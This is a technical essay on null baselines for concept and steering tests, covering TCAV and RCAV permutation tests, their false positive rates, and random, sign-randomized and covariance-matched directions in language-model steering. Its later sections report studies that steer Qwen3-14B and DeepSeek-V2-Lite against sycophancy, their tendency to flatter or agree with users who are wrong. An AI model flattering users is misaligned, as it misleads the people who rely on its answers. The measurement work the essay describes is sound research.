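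This procedure fixes the main fault in TCAV's t-test, which is that the concept images never change. Suppose the "concept" is again 50 photographs picked at random. Shuffling randomly reassigns the images to the two groups, so the original grouping is just another random split, and its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 501 scores. Extra refits make the t-test err more often, but here they only make the p-value more precise.

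The published p-value omits the added 1 that later work such as *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) includes. With 500 refits, the omission raises the actual false positive rate at the 5 percent level only to about 5.2 percent, but after a correction for 20 tests, it raises the rate for each test from 0.25 percent to about 0.4 percent.

### The negative controls

To measure false positives, Pfau and colleagues needed concepts that the network does not use. They paired colours with the class "apron" and textures with the class "great white shark" in GoogLeNet, a classifier for everyday photographs. Aprons come in every colour and sharks have plain skin, so neither concept should affect the classification.

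Without a correction, RCAV found a significant effect in 5 percent of the colour tests and 13 percent of the texture tests. After the Bonferroni correction, it found none. TCAV found a significant effect in every test, with or without the correction.

Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether these pairings are truly unrelated. They look unrelated to a person, but the network may have learned a connection that a person would not think of. For example, photographs of great white sharks usually contain water, which can have a rippled texture. If the network relies on ripples to recognise sharks, some of the rejections of the null hypothesis for textures could be correct.

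Because of this uncertainty, the true error rates could be lower than the percentages, which include every rejection that seems wrong. The uncertainty is unlikely to explain TCAV's results, because the network would have to depend on every colour and every texture in every layer that Pfau and colleagues tested.

Artificial data can provide controls with better-known answers. Keiser Lab's code includes pictures of clothing filled in with textures. T-shirts and shirts each get their own kind of texture, spirals for one and zigzags for the other, while the remaining eight classes share dots and stripes. To test how much a texture matters, the code blends the shirts' texture into pictures of T-shirts and measures the change in the "shirt" probability. It then checks whether RCAV ranks the pictures in the same order as these changes.

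That demonstration tests whether RCAV detects a real dependence. The same pictures would also suit a negative control, because whether a garment has dots or stripes does not indicate which of the eight classes it belongs to. The network could still respond to the difference, but learning it would not have helped the network classify the garments.

### The ablation study

RCAV differs from TCAV in both its score and its null hypothesis, so the controls above cannot show which change caused the improvement. The ablation study tests each of the two scores in three ways. The table gives the share of texture tests on great white sharks that were significant without a correction.

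| Null | RCAV's score | TCAV's score |
|---|---|---|
| Label permutation | 13% | 60% |
| Isotropic random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Holding the score fixed shows the effect of the null. With RCAV's score, replacing the t-test with isotropic directions lowers the rate from 93 to 40 percent, and replacing those with label permutation lowers it to 13 percent. With TCAV's score, the same two replacements lower the rate from 100 to 80 percent, then to 60 percent.

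With the null held fixed, switching from TCAV's score to RCAV's lowers the rate by 47 percentage points under label permutation and by 40 points with isotropic directions, but by only 7 points under the t-test. A better score therefore helps little when the test is badly built. The rate also stays high when label permutation is combined with TCAV's score, so both changes were needed to reach the low rate of 13 percent.

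The 93 percent for the t-test matches the earlier model of TCAV's t-test. In Keiser Lab's code, the t-test uses 500 bootstrap refits, each fitted to images drawn with replacement from the same original set. The spread between these refits roughly equals the error in the original CAV, which corresponds to b/w = 1 in the model and gives 93 percent for 500 runs. The exact match is partly luck, but it supports the explanation that the t-test treats refits of the same images as new evidence.

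Both scores ignore the size of the effect, so it is less obvious why isotropic directions should be easier to beat than label-permuted ones. A likely reason is that activations vary mostly along a few directions, and label-permuted directions lean towards these. Moving along a few shared directions tends to push the class score the same way in many photographs, which makes the direction's own score extreme. An isotropic direction is spread over every dimension, so its effects are more likely to differ in sign from one photograph to the next.

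### How much fifteen tests can prove

The percentages in the ablation study look like counts out of 15, which would match three textures tested in each of the paper's five layers. Two of 15 is 13 percent, 14 of 15 is 93 percent, and the other four cells also correspond to whole-number counts. The paper covers seven concepts, so the remaining four would be colours. Four colours in five layers gives 20 tests for aprons, and one rejection in 20 is 5 percent.

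The code's early-stopping rule supports these counts. To save time, the code can stop drawing null directions once a corrected rejection is impossible. For 500 refits and m tests, it stops when the number of null directions that match the real score reaches 25/m, rounded up. Pfau and colleagues put the saving at up to 250 times, which corresponds to stopping after 2 directions instead of 500. The earliest possible stop is after 2 directions for any m from 13 to 24, which includes both 15 and 20. The counts remain an inference, though, because the repository doesn't include the code for the shark and apron experiments.

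With 2 rejections in 15 tests, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the rejection rate runs from about 2 to 40 percent, so 15 tests can establish little about that rate. The lower limit is the rate at which 2 or more rejections would have a probability of 2.5 percent, and the upper limit is the rate at which 2 or fewer would have that probability.

| Reported rate | Count out of 15 | Exact 95% interval |
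|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2 | 2–40% |
| 40% | 6 | 16–68% |
| 60% | 9 | 32–84% |
| 80% | 12 | 52–96% |
| 93% | 14 | 68–99.8% |
| 100% | 15 | 78–100% |

The 13 percent is compatible with a correct rate of 5 percent, since a valid test would reject at least twice in 15 independent attempts about 17 percent of the time. It is also compatible with a rate several times too high. Even the 0 percent after the Bonferroni correction has an upper limit of 22 percent for the sharks and 17 percent for the aprons.

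All six cells use the same 15 combinations of texture and layer, so we can also compare them in pairs. Only the combinations on which two tests disagree are informative. If the tests were equally prone to reject, either one would be equally likely to be the one that rejected in each disagreement. We can't tell from the published percentages on which combinations each test rejected, but we can work out the best and worst cases.

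With RCAV's score, the difference between label permutation and the t-test is convincing, with a two-sided p-value below .002 regardless of how the two tests' rejections overlap. The evidence for a difference between label permutation and isotropic directions is weaker. The lowest possible p-value is .125, which occurs if the tests disagree four times, always in the same direction. Switching from TCAV's score to RCAV's under label permutation gives a p-value between .016 and .065, depending on the overlap.

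These calculations treat the 15 tests as independent, but they aren't. All 15 use the same network and the same class. The five layers process the same texture images and shark photographs, so a texture with an extreme score in one layer is likely to have one in the next. In Keiser Lab's code, different concepts in a layer can also share one set of 500 null scores.

The textures are probably linked in another way, because the code trains each concept's classifier against all the other concepts in the collection. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the average activations for three equally sized sets of texture examples, the differences of means would be c₁ − (c₂ + c₃)/2 and its two counterparts. These three vectors add up to zero, so any two determine the third. The classifier directions need not sum to exactly zero, but they would be related in a similar way.

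The effective sample size may therefore be closer to three than 15. To estimate RCAV's false positive rate in general, researchers would need to repeat the controls with many classes and several networks.

### Why an exact test can reject 60 percent of the time

At the 5 percent level, a permutation test with correct p-values rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5 percent of the time, whatever score it uses. Label permutation rejects in 60 percent of the tests with TCAV's score, which suggests that its p-values are incorrect or that its null hypothesis is false in many of those tests.

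The permutation test's null hypothesis is exchangeability, which here means that the labels are unrelated to the activations. It doesn't involve the network's output. This hypothesis is false in almost every interesting case. If a layer represents the difference between striped and dotted pictures at all, the labels are not exchangeable, even if every later layer ignores the difference.

Researchers can usually refute exchangeability before they measure any effect on the output. Keiser Lab's code holds back a third of the concept images to check the classifier, and prints a warning if its accuracy is below 80 percent. In the clothing example there are 500 concept images in two equal groups, so about 165 are held back. An accuracy of 80 percent on these is almost eight standard deviations above the 50 percent expected from guessing, so any accuracy that passes the check refutes exchangeability.

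Because the null hypothesis is false, the 5 percent guarantee does not apply. The rejection rate can be anything, depending on how the concept's direction relates to what the network does use.

This can produce a rejection for the wrong reason. Suppose a layer has 100 activations, one of which tracks the picture's contrast. Raising that activation raises the shark score at the same rate in every shark photograph. Raising any of the other 99 has an equally strong effect, but it raises the score in some photographs and lowers it in others, at random.

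A label-permuted direction spreads over all 100 activations, so its component along contrast is typically about 0.1. If that component is positive, a small step along the permuted direction raises the shark score in about 54 percent of photographs, and the RCAV score is about 0.04. If it is negative, the step lowers the shark score in about 54 percent, and the RCAV score is about −0.04.

Now suppose striped pictures have more contrast than the others, so the real CAV has a component of 0.5 along contrast. A small step along this CAV raises the shark score in about 72 percent of the photographs, for an RCAV score of 0.22. Almost none of the 500 label-permuted directions will match that, so the test rejects the null hypothesis. The rejection is correct, because the striped pictures do differ from the others. But the network is responding to contrast, and would respond the same way to any high-contrast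 picture without stripes.

This is the entanglement problem that Nicolson and colleagues describe, and they list RCAV among the earlier studies that could have benefited from checking for it. More shuffles would not help, because every shuffle also breaks the link between the labels and contrast. A researcher could instead match the two groups of images on contrast before fitting the CAV, or shuffle labels only among images with similar contrast. Both remedies work only for differences the researcher has thought of.

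A rejection still means that the real labels produce a direction with a more consistent effect than almost any other way of dividing the same images. This rules out that the effect comes merely from fitting a classifier to these images, and TCAV's t-test does not rule that out. To conclude that the network uses stripes, a researcher also needs evidence that the direction represents stripes and nothing else.

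If the labels were exchangeable, both scores in the ablation study would have rates of about 5 percent under label permutation. RCAV's score may have the lower rate, 13 percent rather than 60, because it is better at ignoring concepts that the network represents but does not use, or because it detects less of everything, including real dependence. Only tests on concepts that the network is known to use can distinguish these explanations.

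### Ties near the output

RCAV's test has no power in the last layers. In a last hidden layer where every TCAV score is 0 or 1, a step along a given direction also changes the raw class score by the same amount in every photograph. Every direction therefore scores 0.5 or −0.5, including the real CAV and all 500 label-permuted ones. The p-value is the share of null directions that score at least as far from zero as the real CAV, so it equals 500/500, or 1, even if the class depends entirely on the concept.

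With softmax, the probability of "shark" rises only if its raw score increases by more than a weighted average of the changes in all the classes' raw scores. The weights depend on which other classes are plausible for that photograph, so with many classes, the probability can change the opposite way in a few photographs from how it changes in the rest. But if the same other classes are plausible in most of the photographs, nearly every direction will still score close to 0.5 or −0.5.

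The loss of power can make the false positive rate look lower than it is. If one of the five layers behaved this way, three of the 15 shark tests could never have rejected the null hypothesis. Two rejections among the other 12 would be a rate of 17 percent.

Ties might also explain some of TCAV's 60 percent. For RCAV's score, Keiser Lab's code counts null directions that score at least as far from the midpoint as the real CAV, but for TCAV's score it counts only those that score further away. No direction can score further from the midpoint than 0 or 1, so a CAV with a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1 always gets a p-value of 0. If every null direction ties with the real CAV, the p-value is 1 for RCAV's score and 0 for TCAV's.

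TCAV's version of the permutation test is not valid when ties are common. If two of the five layers gave TCAV scores of exactly 0 or 1 for every texture, the treatment of ties alone could account for six of the nine rejections under label permutation. The row for isotropic directions has the same problem, because the code compares TCAV scores in the same way there.

We can't tell how much this affected the published numbers, because the shark experiments may have used a different version of the code. Running both scores with the same rule for ties would show the effect. Until then, the comparison between the two scores is less reliable than the comparison between the t-test and label permutation for RCAV's score, where the difference is much larger and does not depend on this rule.

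A permutation test that used the size of the effect would regain some statistical power near the output. In the last layer, every direction moves the raw score consistently, but some move it further than others. The test could rank directions by the average change they cause, or by the smooth vote of Schnoor and colleagues, which also grows with the slope. However, the result would then depend more on how the researcher scales the directions.

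### Later evidence

No later study appears to have repeated the six-cell comparison, on GoogLeNet or any other network. The t-test remains in use. In 2026, Wenkmann and Garreau still described a two-tailed t-test as the final step of TCAV.

Other researchers have reused RCAV's test without measuring its error rate again. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applies it to directions in deep vision networks. An algorithm finds these directions without concept labels, so label permutation is not directly available. The paper describes the test as a comparison with random directions. If those random directions are isotropic, the relevant error rate from the ablation study is 40 percent rather than 13 percent.

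*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) tests TCAV on a better-controlled negative case than aprons or sharks. It compares skin cancer classifiers trained on the true labels with one trained on permuted labels, which had no real link between image and diagnosis to learn. A valid method should find much weaker concept effects in the permuted-label classifier. The study set the limit in advance, requiring the largest effect there to be at most 0.25 times the median of the largest effects in the other classifiers. TCAV failed, with a ratio of 0.834. Its results also agreed poorly between two classifiers that differed only in their random seed (correlation 0.318).

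This control confirms, without relying on a person's guess about which concepts are irrelevant, that TCAV can report large concept effects where the network had little opportunity to learn any. However, it measures the size of TCAV's scores, so it doesn't provide a false positive rate for any particular significance test.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how language models explain their own answers, makes the closest later comparison of null hypotheses. It fits directions for the answer options in multiple-choice questions where a cue points to one option, then compares their effects with those of two kinds of null direction. Label-permuted directions are refitted after shuffling the option labels, and covariance-matched random directions have the same variances and correlations as real activations.

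Shuffling can make a null too easy to beat if the shuffled data provide less information for fitting a direction than the real data. The researchers checked 200 shuffles in each split of the data and found that this never happened. In their experiments, label permutation was the stricter test and the one that separated the real directions from the null.

The shark tests showed a difference in the same direction, 13 percent against 40 percent, but there were too few tests to establish it. In Luo and colleagues' experiment on sycophancy, sign-randomized directions were likewise harder to beat than isotropic ones. These studies used different models, directions and scores, so the greater strictness of shuffled labels is less likely to be peculiar to GoogLeNet.

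## Random and sign-randomized directions in language-model steering

Luo and colleagues tested a sycophancy direction in Qwen3-14B. It passed the comparison with isotropic directions but narrowly failed the one with sign-randomized directions. Many of the sign-randomized directions point almost the same way as the original, which affects how to interpret the failure. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a different problem, which neither comparison can detect. Their direction was meant to favour an answer's meaning, but it largely favoured the letter printed next to that answer.

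### Matching directions by their side effects

Outperforming a random direction that barely disturbs the model is weak evidence about a concept, so Luo and colleagues matched directions by their effect on unrelated prompts instead of by length. They measured this effect with the KL divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if the two are identical. At 0.1, an output drawn from the original distribution is typically about 10 percent less probable under the new one. For each direction, they searched for a steering coefficient c that gave an average KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens on a set of neutral prompts. The search never used the sycophancy score, so it could not bias the comparison towards the real direction.

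For small steps, two approximations show what this matching does:

KL ≈ ½c² · vᵀFv

change in score ≈ c · (∇g · v)

F is the Fisher information, a d × d matrix that describes how strongly the model's output probabilities respond when the activations move. The number vᵀFv is that response for movement along v. Solving the first line for c and substituting it into the second gives

change in score ≈ √(2·KL) · (∇g · v) / √(vᵀFv)

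Fixing the KL divergence lets us compare how far each direction moves the behaviour score for the same disturbance to unrelated predictions. If we fix only the length, a direction can move the score further just because it disturbs all predictions more.

Suppose two directions of length 1 have the same slope, ∇g · v = 0.3, but vᵀFv is 0.002 for the first and 0.05 for the second. At c = 5, each raises the score by 1.5, but the KL divergence is 0.025 for the first and 0.625 for the second. The KL divergence reaches 0.1 at c = 10 for the first direction, where the score rises by 3, and at c = 2 for the second, where it rises by 0.6.

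Steering usually happens many layers before the output, so F has to account for the effect of the later layers. *FishBack* (2026) gives the formula JᵀHJ, where H is the Fisher information at the final layer and J describes how the final layer's activations respond to a change at the steered layer. Multiplying v by J gives the change at the final layer, and H is then used to measure how much that change affects the output probabilities.

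Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, provides some evidence that the result of a steering test depends on how the random directions are matched to the fitted one. Raj tested 109 steering settings across four models and seven behaviours, comparing the fitted direction in each setting with 20 random directions of equal length and 20 matched by KL divergence. The fitted direction's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile for equal-length directions in 105 settings, but exceeded that for KL-matched directions in only 92. In Mistral 7B, the count fell from 30 of 30 to 24 of 30.

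The result of matching by KL divergence depends on the neutral prompts and on how many tokens the researcher includes. Matching also makes directions comparable at only one strength, so their ranking might change if all of them were stronger or weaker. A random direction that has little effect on the output needs a large coefficient to reach the same KL divergence, which can push the activations far outside their usual range.

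### The three nulls and the result

The three null families preserve different amounts of the real data. Isotropic directions, which RCAV's ablation study also used, preserve none. Principal-component directions are random mixtures of the top eight principal components, so they stay where the activations vary most. Sign-randomized directions reuse the measured differences within the pairs.

Luo and colleagues steered at layer 28 on 128 items, each with two possible answers, and measured the change in the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers. The real direction raised this gap by 4.23 on average.

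| Null family | 95th percentile of effect | SD of cosine with real direction | Cosine of .5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | .014 | 0% |
| Principal-component | 3.84 | .338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | .577 | 25.3% |

The real direction narrowly failed the test against sign-randomized directions. Four of the 320 sign-randomized directions exceeded it, giving a p-value of .01558, above the threshold of .01. If only two had exceeded it, the p-value would have been 3/321, or .00935, and the direction would have passed. If four in 320 exceed the real direction on average, a new set of 320 would contain two or fewer that do so about a quarter of the time. The failure is valid under the rule that Luo and colleagues fixed in advance, but the direction could easily pass a repeat of the test.

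### Random directions have an average effect

The isotropic directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, 26.5 percent of the real direction's effect. A test against zero would therefore be almost useless here, because a typical random direction could pass it.

For small steps, the average effect of isotropic random directions should be close to zero, because v and −v are equally likely and their effects should cancel. A clearly positive average suggests that the steps were large enough for disturbance itself to shift the score. Perhaps almost any disturbance weakens the model's preference for the flattering answer, but Luo and colleagues did not test this.

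Subtracting 1.12 from 4.23 does not give the part of the effect due to sycophancy. Luo and colleagues also steered along the opposite of the real direction, which changed the score by −3.90. The average of 4.23 and −3.90 is about 0.17, so very little of the real direction's effect stays the same when the direction is reversed.

In Raj's experiments, all three kinds of null direction had average effects near zero. This does not necessarily conflict with the 26.5 percent, because Raj measured progress in the intended direction and averaged over settings that increase a behaviour and settings that decrease it. A disturbance that always pushed the behaviour the same way would count as progress in some settings and a setback in others, so its effects could cancel out in the average.

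### Why sign-randomized directions resemble the original

Random sign flips make the average difference much shorter, but its alignment with the original direction remains surprisingly strong.

Let dᵢ be the difference within pair i, u the original direction scaled to length 1, and pᵢ = dᵢ · u the part of dᵢ that lies along u. With random signs εᵢ, each equal to 1 or −1, the new average is

v = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ

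and its part along u is

v · u = (1/n) Σ εᵢpᵢ

The signs are independent and average zero, so this part is zero on average. Its typical size is rms(pᵢ)/√n, where rms is the root mean square, the square root of the average square. The length of v shrinks at the same rate. The squared length contains the squared lengths of all the differences, plus products of different pairs that average zero, so the typical length is rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n. The cosine between v and u is the first quantity divided by the second, and √n cancels:

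standard deviation of cosine ≈ A = rms(pᵢ) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

A is close to 1 if the differences mostly lie along one line, and close to 0 if each pair mostly differs in its own way.

For example, suppose there are 128 pairs and each difference has length 10, with 6 units along u and 8 units in unrelated directions. Without sign flips, the average keeps all 6 units along u, while the unrelated parts mostly cancel to about 0.7. With random flips, the average has about 0.5 units along u and about 0.7 elsewhere. It is only about a seventh as long as the original average, but its typical cosine with u is still 0.6.

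Matching by KL divergence then removes the difference in length, because it chooses a coefficient for each direction that brings its disturbance to the target. This magnifies the short flipped average, including the part along u.

For the sycophancy direction, Luo and colleagues calculated A = .606, and the cosines of the 320 sign-randomized directions had a standard deviation of .577. About one in twenty of these directions had a cosine of at least .9. The cosines of the isotropic directions had a standard deviation of .014, which matches 1/√d for about 5,000 dimensions.

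Collecting more pairs does not help, because the formula does not contain n. Luo and colleagues simulated sign-randomized directions for 21 combinations of data set and layer, covering two behaviours and two related Qwen models. The standard deviation of the cosine ranged from .440 to .921, and A predicted it with a correlation of .979. The approximation is less accurate when some pairs have much longer differences than others. The simulations don't show whether such strong alignment also occurs in other model families.

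The principal-component directions tend to align partly with the real direction because they were drawn at random from the eight main dimensions of the activations, where most of the real direction also lies. If it lay entirely within those dimensions, its cosines with the random directions would have a standard deviation of 1/√8, or .354. The measured value is .338, which implies that about nine tenths of the real direction's squared length lies there.

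### How the effect grows with alignment

Luo and colleagues could reconstruct all 960 null directions from the saved random seed and compare each direction's effect with its cosine. The bins in their table contain 846 of these directions.

| Average cosine with real direction | Draws | Average effect | Share of real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −.883 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −.491 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
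| −.123 | 102 | 1.09 | 26% |
| −.001 | 374 | 1.23 | 29% |
| .120 | 53 | 2.31 | 54% |
| .299 | 82 | 3.07 | 73% |
| .491 | 63 | 3.60 | 85% |
| .689 | 55 | 3.84 | 91% |
| .900 | 26 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1 (the real direction) | 1 | 4.23 | 100% |

The effect rises steeply at first as a direction's cosine with the real direction increases, then levels off. A direction with a cosine of 0.3 shares only 9 percent of its squared length with the real one, yet directions in that bin had 73 percent of the real direction's effect on average, well above the 95th percentile for isotropic directions. Outperforming isotropic directions therefore shows that the real direction has a larger effect than directions almost perpendicular to it, but many other directions would pass the same test.

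Luo and colleagues planned this analysis only after seeing the audit's result, and it covers one behaviour at one layer of one model. The table also pools three families that differ in other ways besides their cosines. However, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was .94 within the sign-randomized family alone, so differences between families do not fully explain the pattern.

Luo and colleagues found a similar levelling off in a separate experiment, in which they built directions with a chosen cosine to the gradient of the behaviour score. Raising this cosine tenfold, from .02 to .20, increased the effect only 2.5-fold, from 1.70 to 4.27. The real direction had a cosine of .154 with the gradient. When steering is this strong, the small-step formula poorly predicts how much larger one direction's effect will be than another's.

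The same experiment gives a rough idea of each comparison's power. A constructed direction began to beat all 320 isotropic directions when its cosine with the gradient was between .05 and .07. It needed a cosine of .20 to exceed the 95th percentile of all three families, even though that test was easier and used only 100 draws from each. The real direction falls between these two thresholds. An effect must therefore be considerably stronger to pass a test against closely related directions.

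Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, give an example of a steering vector that beats a random direction but not a vector made for a different task. They steered a Qwen model towards turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, and measured the effect as a share of the effect of copying in activations from correct prompts. The steering vector scored .544, a random direction of equal length scored .175, and the vector made for a different task, also of equal length, scored at least .612. In a Llama model steered to translate English into Spanish, the intended vector scored .824 and no comparison direction exceeded .085. Each result comes from one task and one layer, chosen because steering worked well there.

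### Two readings of the failed comparison

The p-value of .01558 can be interpreted as an ordinary randomization-test p-value. The test is valid if the signs are exchangeable, whatever the cosines between the randomized directions and the real one. Many randomized directions may be close to the real one, and the test accounts for them by comparing their effects with the real effect.

The result can also be read as a limit on what the test can distinguish. All four directions that beat the real one were close to it, with cosines of .80, .86, .87 and .93. The test found that some directions similar to the original reduce sycophancy at least as well, which would be expected even if the model really used the concept. It did not find this for unrelated directions. Luo and colleagues accept both readings and keep the failure as their official result.

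The limit becomes severe when all the pairs have similar differences. If the differences are identical, every sign-randomized direction points either along the original or directly against it, except in the rare case where the signs cancel completely. About half of the null directions then tie with the original, so the p-value is about .5 however strongly the model depends on the concept. A direction computed from more consistent pairs can therefore be harder to validate with this test. In one of the 21 combinations, 48 percent of the simulated null directions had cosines of at least .5 with the original.

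A researcher could restore the power by comparing the lengths of the average differences before rescaling them. In the earlier example, the lengths would be about 6 for the real labels and 0.9 for the flipped ones. But a gap between these lengths would show only that the two kinds of example have different activations, not that this difference affects the output.

The assumption of exchangeability also needs justification. Luo and colleagues describe a set of examples in which every positive answer began with "No" and every negative answer with "Yes". A test on such examples could reject the null hypothesis because of these words and not the concept, the same problem that arises when striped pictures all come from one website.

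They checked for a less obvious threat to exchangeability by looking for differences linked to whether a claim was true or to how the prompt was worded. They found such differences in 19 of 30 tests on the geometry of the activations. When they kept only the sign flips that were roughly balanced across these groups, none of the four decisions they rechecked changed. This is reassuring about those decisions, but it can't establish exchangeability.

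Raj's larger set of behaviours suggests that sign-randomized directions are often a stricter control than isotropic ones. The fitted direction's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of sign-randomized effects in 79 of 109 settings, compared with 105 for isotropic directions of equal length. The difference was largest in Llama 3.1 8B, where the counts were 17 and 29 of 32. With only 20 draws per setting, this percentile lies between the two largest null effects, so a meaningless direction would exceed it about 5 to 10 percent of the time. Raj treats the counts as descriptive, not as significance tests.

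### The items that steering helps least

The average score can improve even when steering makes the model worse on some items. Luo and colleagues therefore added a lower-tail criterion. They ranked the 128 items by change in score and took the seventh-lowest change, which is roughly the fifth percentile. To pass, the real direction had to do better on this number than the null directions.

It failed against all three families. The seventh-smallest change was −1.50, and the corrected p-values were .969, .872 and .794.

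The full audit required a direction to succeed on both the average and the lower tail against every family, which strictly limits false positives. If any of the six null hypotheses is true, its test rejects with probability at most α, so the probability that all six tests reject is also at most α. The joint claim therefore needs no Holm correction, which matters only for separate claims about each family. The sycophancy direction would have failed even without the correction, because its uncorrected p-value against sign-randomized directions was .0156, which is above α.

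Requiring six successes makes false negatives more likely, and Luo and colleagues did not measure the power of the lower-tail criterion. Their experiment with constructed directions calibrated only the average effect. They therefore treat the failure as a lack of evidence for the claim and do not conclude that steering has no effect.

Low power is probably not the whole explanation. If the three p-values follow the order in which the paper introduces the families, undoing Holm's correction shows that 310 of the 320 isotropic directions did at least as well as the real direction on the lower tail. A direction with a strong average effect can also do more damage to the items that respond badly, which would fit these numbers.

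### Positive controls

To check that a working direction could pass the audit, Luo and colleagues ran positive controls with directions that they expected to work. They used 512 test items and 999 null directions per family. A direction that makes the model continue English text in French passed every part of the audit in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A direction for making text less toxic passed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but failed in Qwen3-14B.

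These results show that the lower-tail criterion can be met. They are weaker evidence about the sign-randomized comparison, because the controls used a different version of it. For the controls, Luo and colleagues assigned exactly eight positive and eight negative signs in every block of 16 pairs, rather than flipping each sign independently. This completely cancels any component shared equally by all the pairs, whereas independent flips leave some of it. The null was therefore probably easier to beat for the positive controls than for the sycophancy direction.

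Balanced sign flips also lack the exact guarantee on the false-positive rate that independent flips provide, because they exclude the unflipped data and so do not form a group. The excess of false positives may be small when there are many pairs.

None of the three passes held up in a sensitivity analysis at Γ = 1.10. Luo and colleagues do not define Γ. In statistics, Γ usually sets the largest allowed departure from even odds, so 1.10 would let a sign be positive up to 52.4 percent of the time. If Γ means that here, a very slight bias toward one sign is enough to make the results inconclusive. That bias would leave about 5 percent of the shared component in every flipped average, roughly as much as chance alone leaves with 440 pairs.

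### Prompts in which the user is right

A direction that makes a model contradict its users would appear to reduce sycophancy if every user in the test is wrong. Luo and colleagues checked for this with 64 facts from a science question set, using each fact in one prompt where the user was wrong and another where the user was right. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with two scoring methods, one based on complete answer choices and the other on the probabilities of the correct and incorrect continuations.

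Steering improved the score when the user was wrong in all four combinations of model and scoring method. In three of them, it also lowered the score by more than the allowed margin when the user was right. This pattern fits a general tendency to oppose the user better than it fits a tendency to correct mistakes. The exception was Qwen3-14B scored on complete answer choices, but its accuracy when the user was wrong fell from 80 to 78 percent despite the improved score.

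Comparison with null directions could not have shown whether the direction makes the model oppose the user or correct the user. Both produce large effects when the user is wrong, and either could have a larger effect than any number of random directions. The researcher can tell them apart only by including prompts on which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

Three people rated the models' free-text answers, and the results differed again. With steering, DeepSeek-V2-Lite stated the correct fact to users who were wrong 17 percentage points more often, with no clear loss when users were right. The increase was under 2 points for Qwen3-14B, which had done better on answer choices. A claim that a direction reduces sycophancy therefore needs to specify how sycophancy was measured.

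### What happens when the answers change letters

Gao and colleagues tested a similar ambiguity in multiple-choice questions about social norms. Each question described a behaviour in some context, and the model had to classify it as taboo, normal or expected. When they built the directions, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, so a direction from taboo to expected was also a direction from A to C.

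They then kept the directions fixed and changed what the letters meant. If A means expected, B taboo and C normal, a direction that follows meaning should favour A, while one that follows the original letter should favour C. The table gives the average effects in four models, after subtracting the effects of random directions. Each effect is a change in the difference between the log-probabilities of two answers.

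| Meanings of A, B and C | Effect following original letters | Effect following meanings |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Under the original lettering, the two explanations make the same prediction, so the large effect of 4.63 can't distinguish them. Under all five new letterings, the effect followed the old letters more than the meanings. With A and C swapped, the effect on the intended meaning was almost exactly zero.

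Gao and colleagues also replaced the letters with the words they stood for, and with invented codewords such as "wug" for expected. They divided each average effect by its spread across test pairs, which gave 4.94 for the original letters, 0.00 for the swapped letters, 5.49 for the words and 4.71 for the codewords. The sizes of these numbers are not directly comparable because the answer formats differ, but the positive results for words and codewords show that the directions could favour the intended meaning when none of the original letters was available.

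The label "towards expected" is therefore incomplete. The direction also steers the model towards the letter that used to mean "expected", and the balance between the two effects depends on the answer format. Shih and colleagues found something similar when they changed which labels stood for which answers. The unsteered models followed the new assignment, but the steering effect did not reverse.

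Gao and colleagues found that the letter effect was concentrated in the few dimensions that most strongly affected the model's choice between letters. These dimensions held 15.4 percent of the directions' squared length but retained 96.3 percent of the letter effect, far more than covariance-matched random directions produced within the same dimensions. Directions built from activations recorded before the answer options appeared had almost no letter effect, but they also had hardly any effect on meaning.

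The pattern varied across models and experiments. In a fuller experiment that also varied the order of the options and replaced A, B and C with other symbols, the steering effect followed meaning more than the original letters in Qwen2.5-7B, but followed the original letters more in the other three models. On a different data set, which asked whether actions were bad, ok or good, the average effect followed meaning more under every new lettering. That experiment also used different layers and a different steering strength, so the data set may not be the only reason for the difference.

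Gao and colleagues used five random directions as controls for each fitted direction, so the simulation p-value cannot fall below 1/6. Testing the directions on more questions would not lower this minimum, because each random direction provides only one draw from the null distribution.

The study used its five controls to estimate an average random effect and subtract it, and five are enough for that. The choice of control made little difference, since the standardized effect for the original letters stayed between 4.84 and 5.06 across the five. The study's narrow confidence intervals come from resampling groups of test questions, so they measure how much the results might change with other questions, not how often a random direction would do equally well. The comparison between letters and meanings uses the same fitted direction throughout, so it doesn't depend on a random-direction p-value.

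The researchers also tried to remove the letter effect from the directions themselves by building one under each of the six possible letterings and averaging them, so that no letter consistently went with one meaning. In the fuller experiment, this reduced the advantage of letters over meanings in all four models, and only Mistral 7B still followed the letters slightly more than the meanings. The averaged directions had a much smaller effect under the original lettering (1.26 instead of 4.62) but a larger effect when the answers were written as words (3.91 instead of 2.85).

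## Random directions drawn to resemble real activations

Isotropic random directions weight every dimension of the activation space equally, but real activations vary far more along some dimensions than others. A fitted direction usually lies where the activations vary, so it can beat isotropic directions for that reason alone. Covariance-matched random directions are a fairer baseline because they share the variances and correlations of real activations. But when one dimension holds most of the variance, nearly all of these directions point along it, and the comparison can become meaningless.

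### How to draw a matched direction

1. Run the model on many ordinary inputs and record the activations at the chosen layer.
2. Compute their covariance matrix, and from it the principal components u₁, …, u_d and the variance λᵢ along each one.
3. Draw d independent standard normal numbers z₁, …, z_d and form x = √λ₁·z₁u₁ + … + √λ_d·z_du_d.
4. Divide x by its length.
5. Steer along the result or remove it, exactly as for the real direction, and repeat with new draws.

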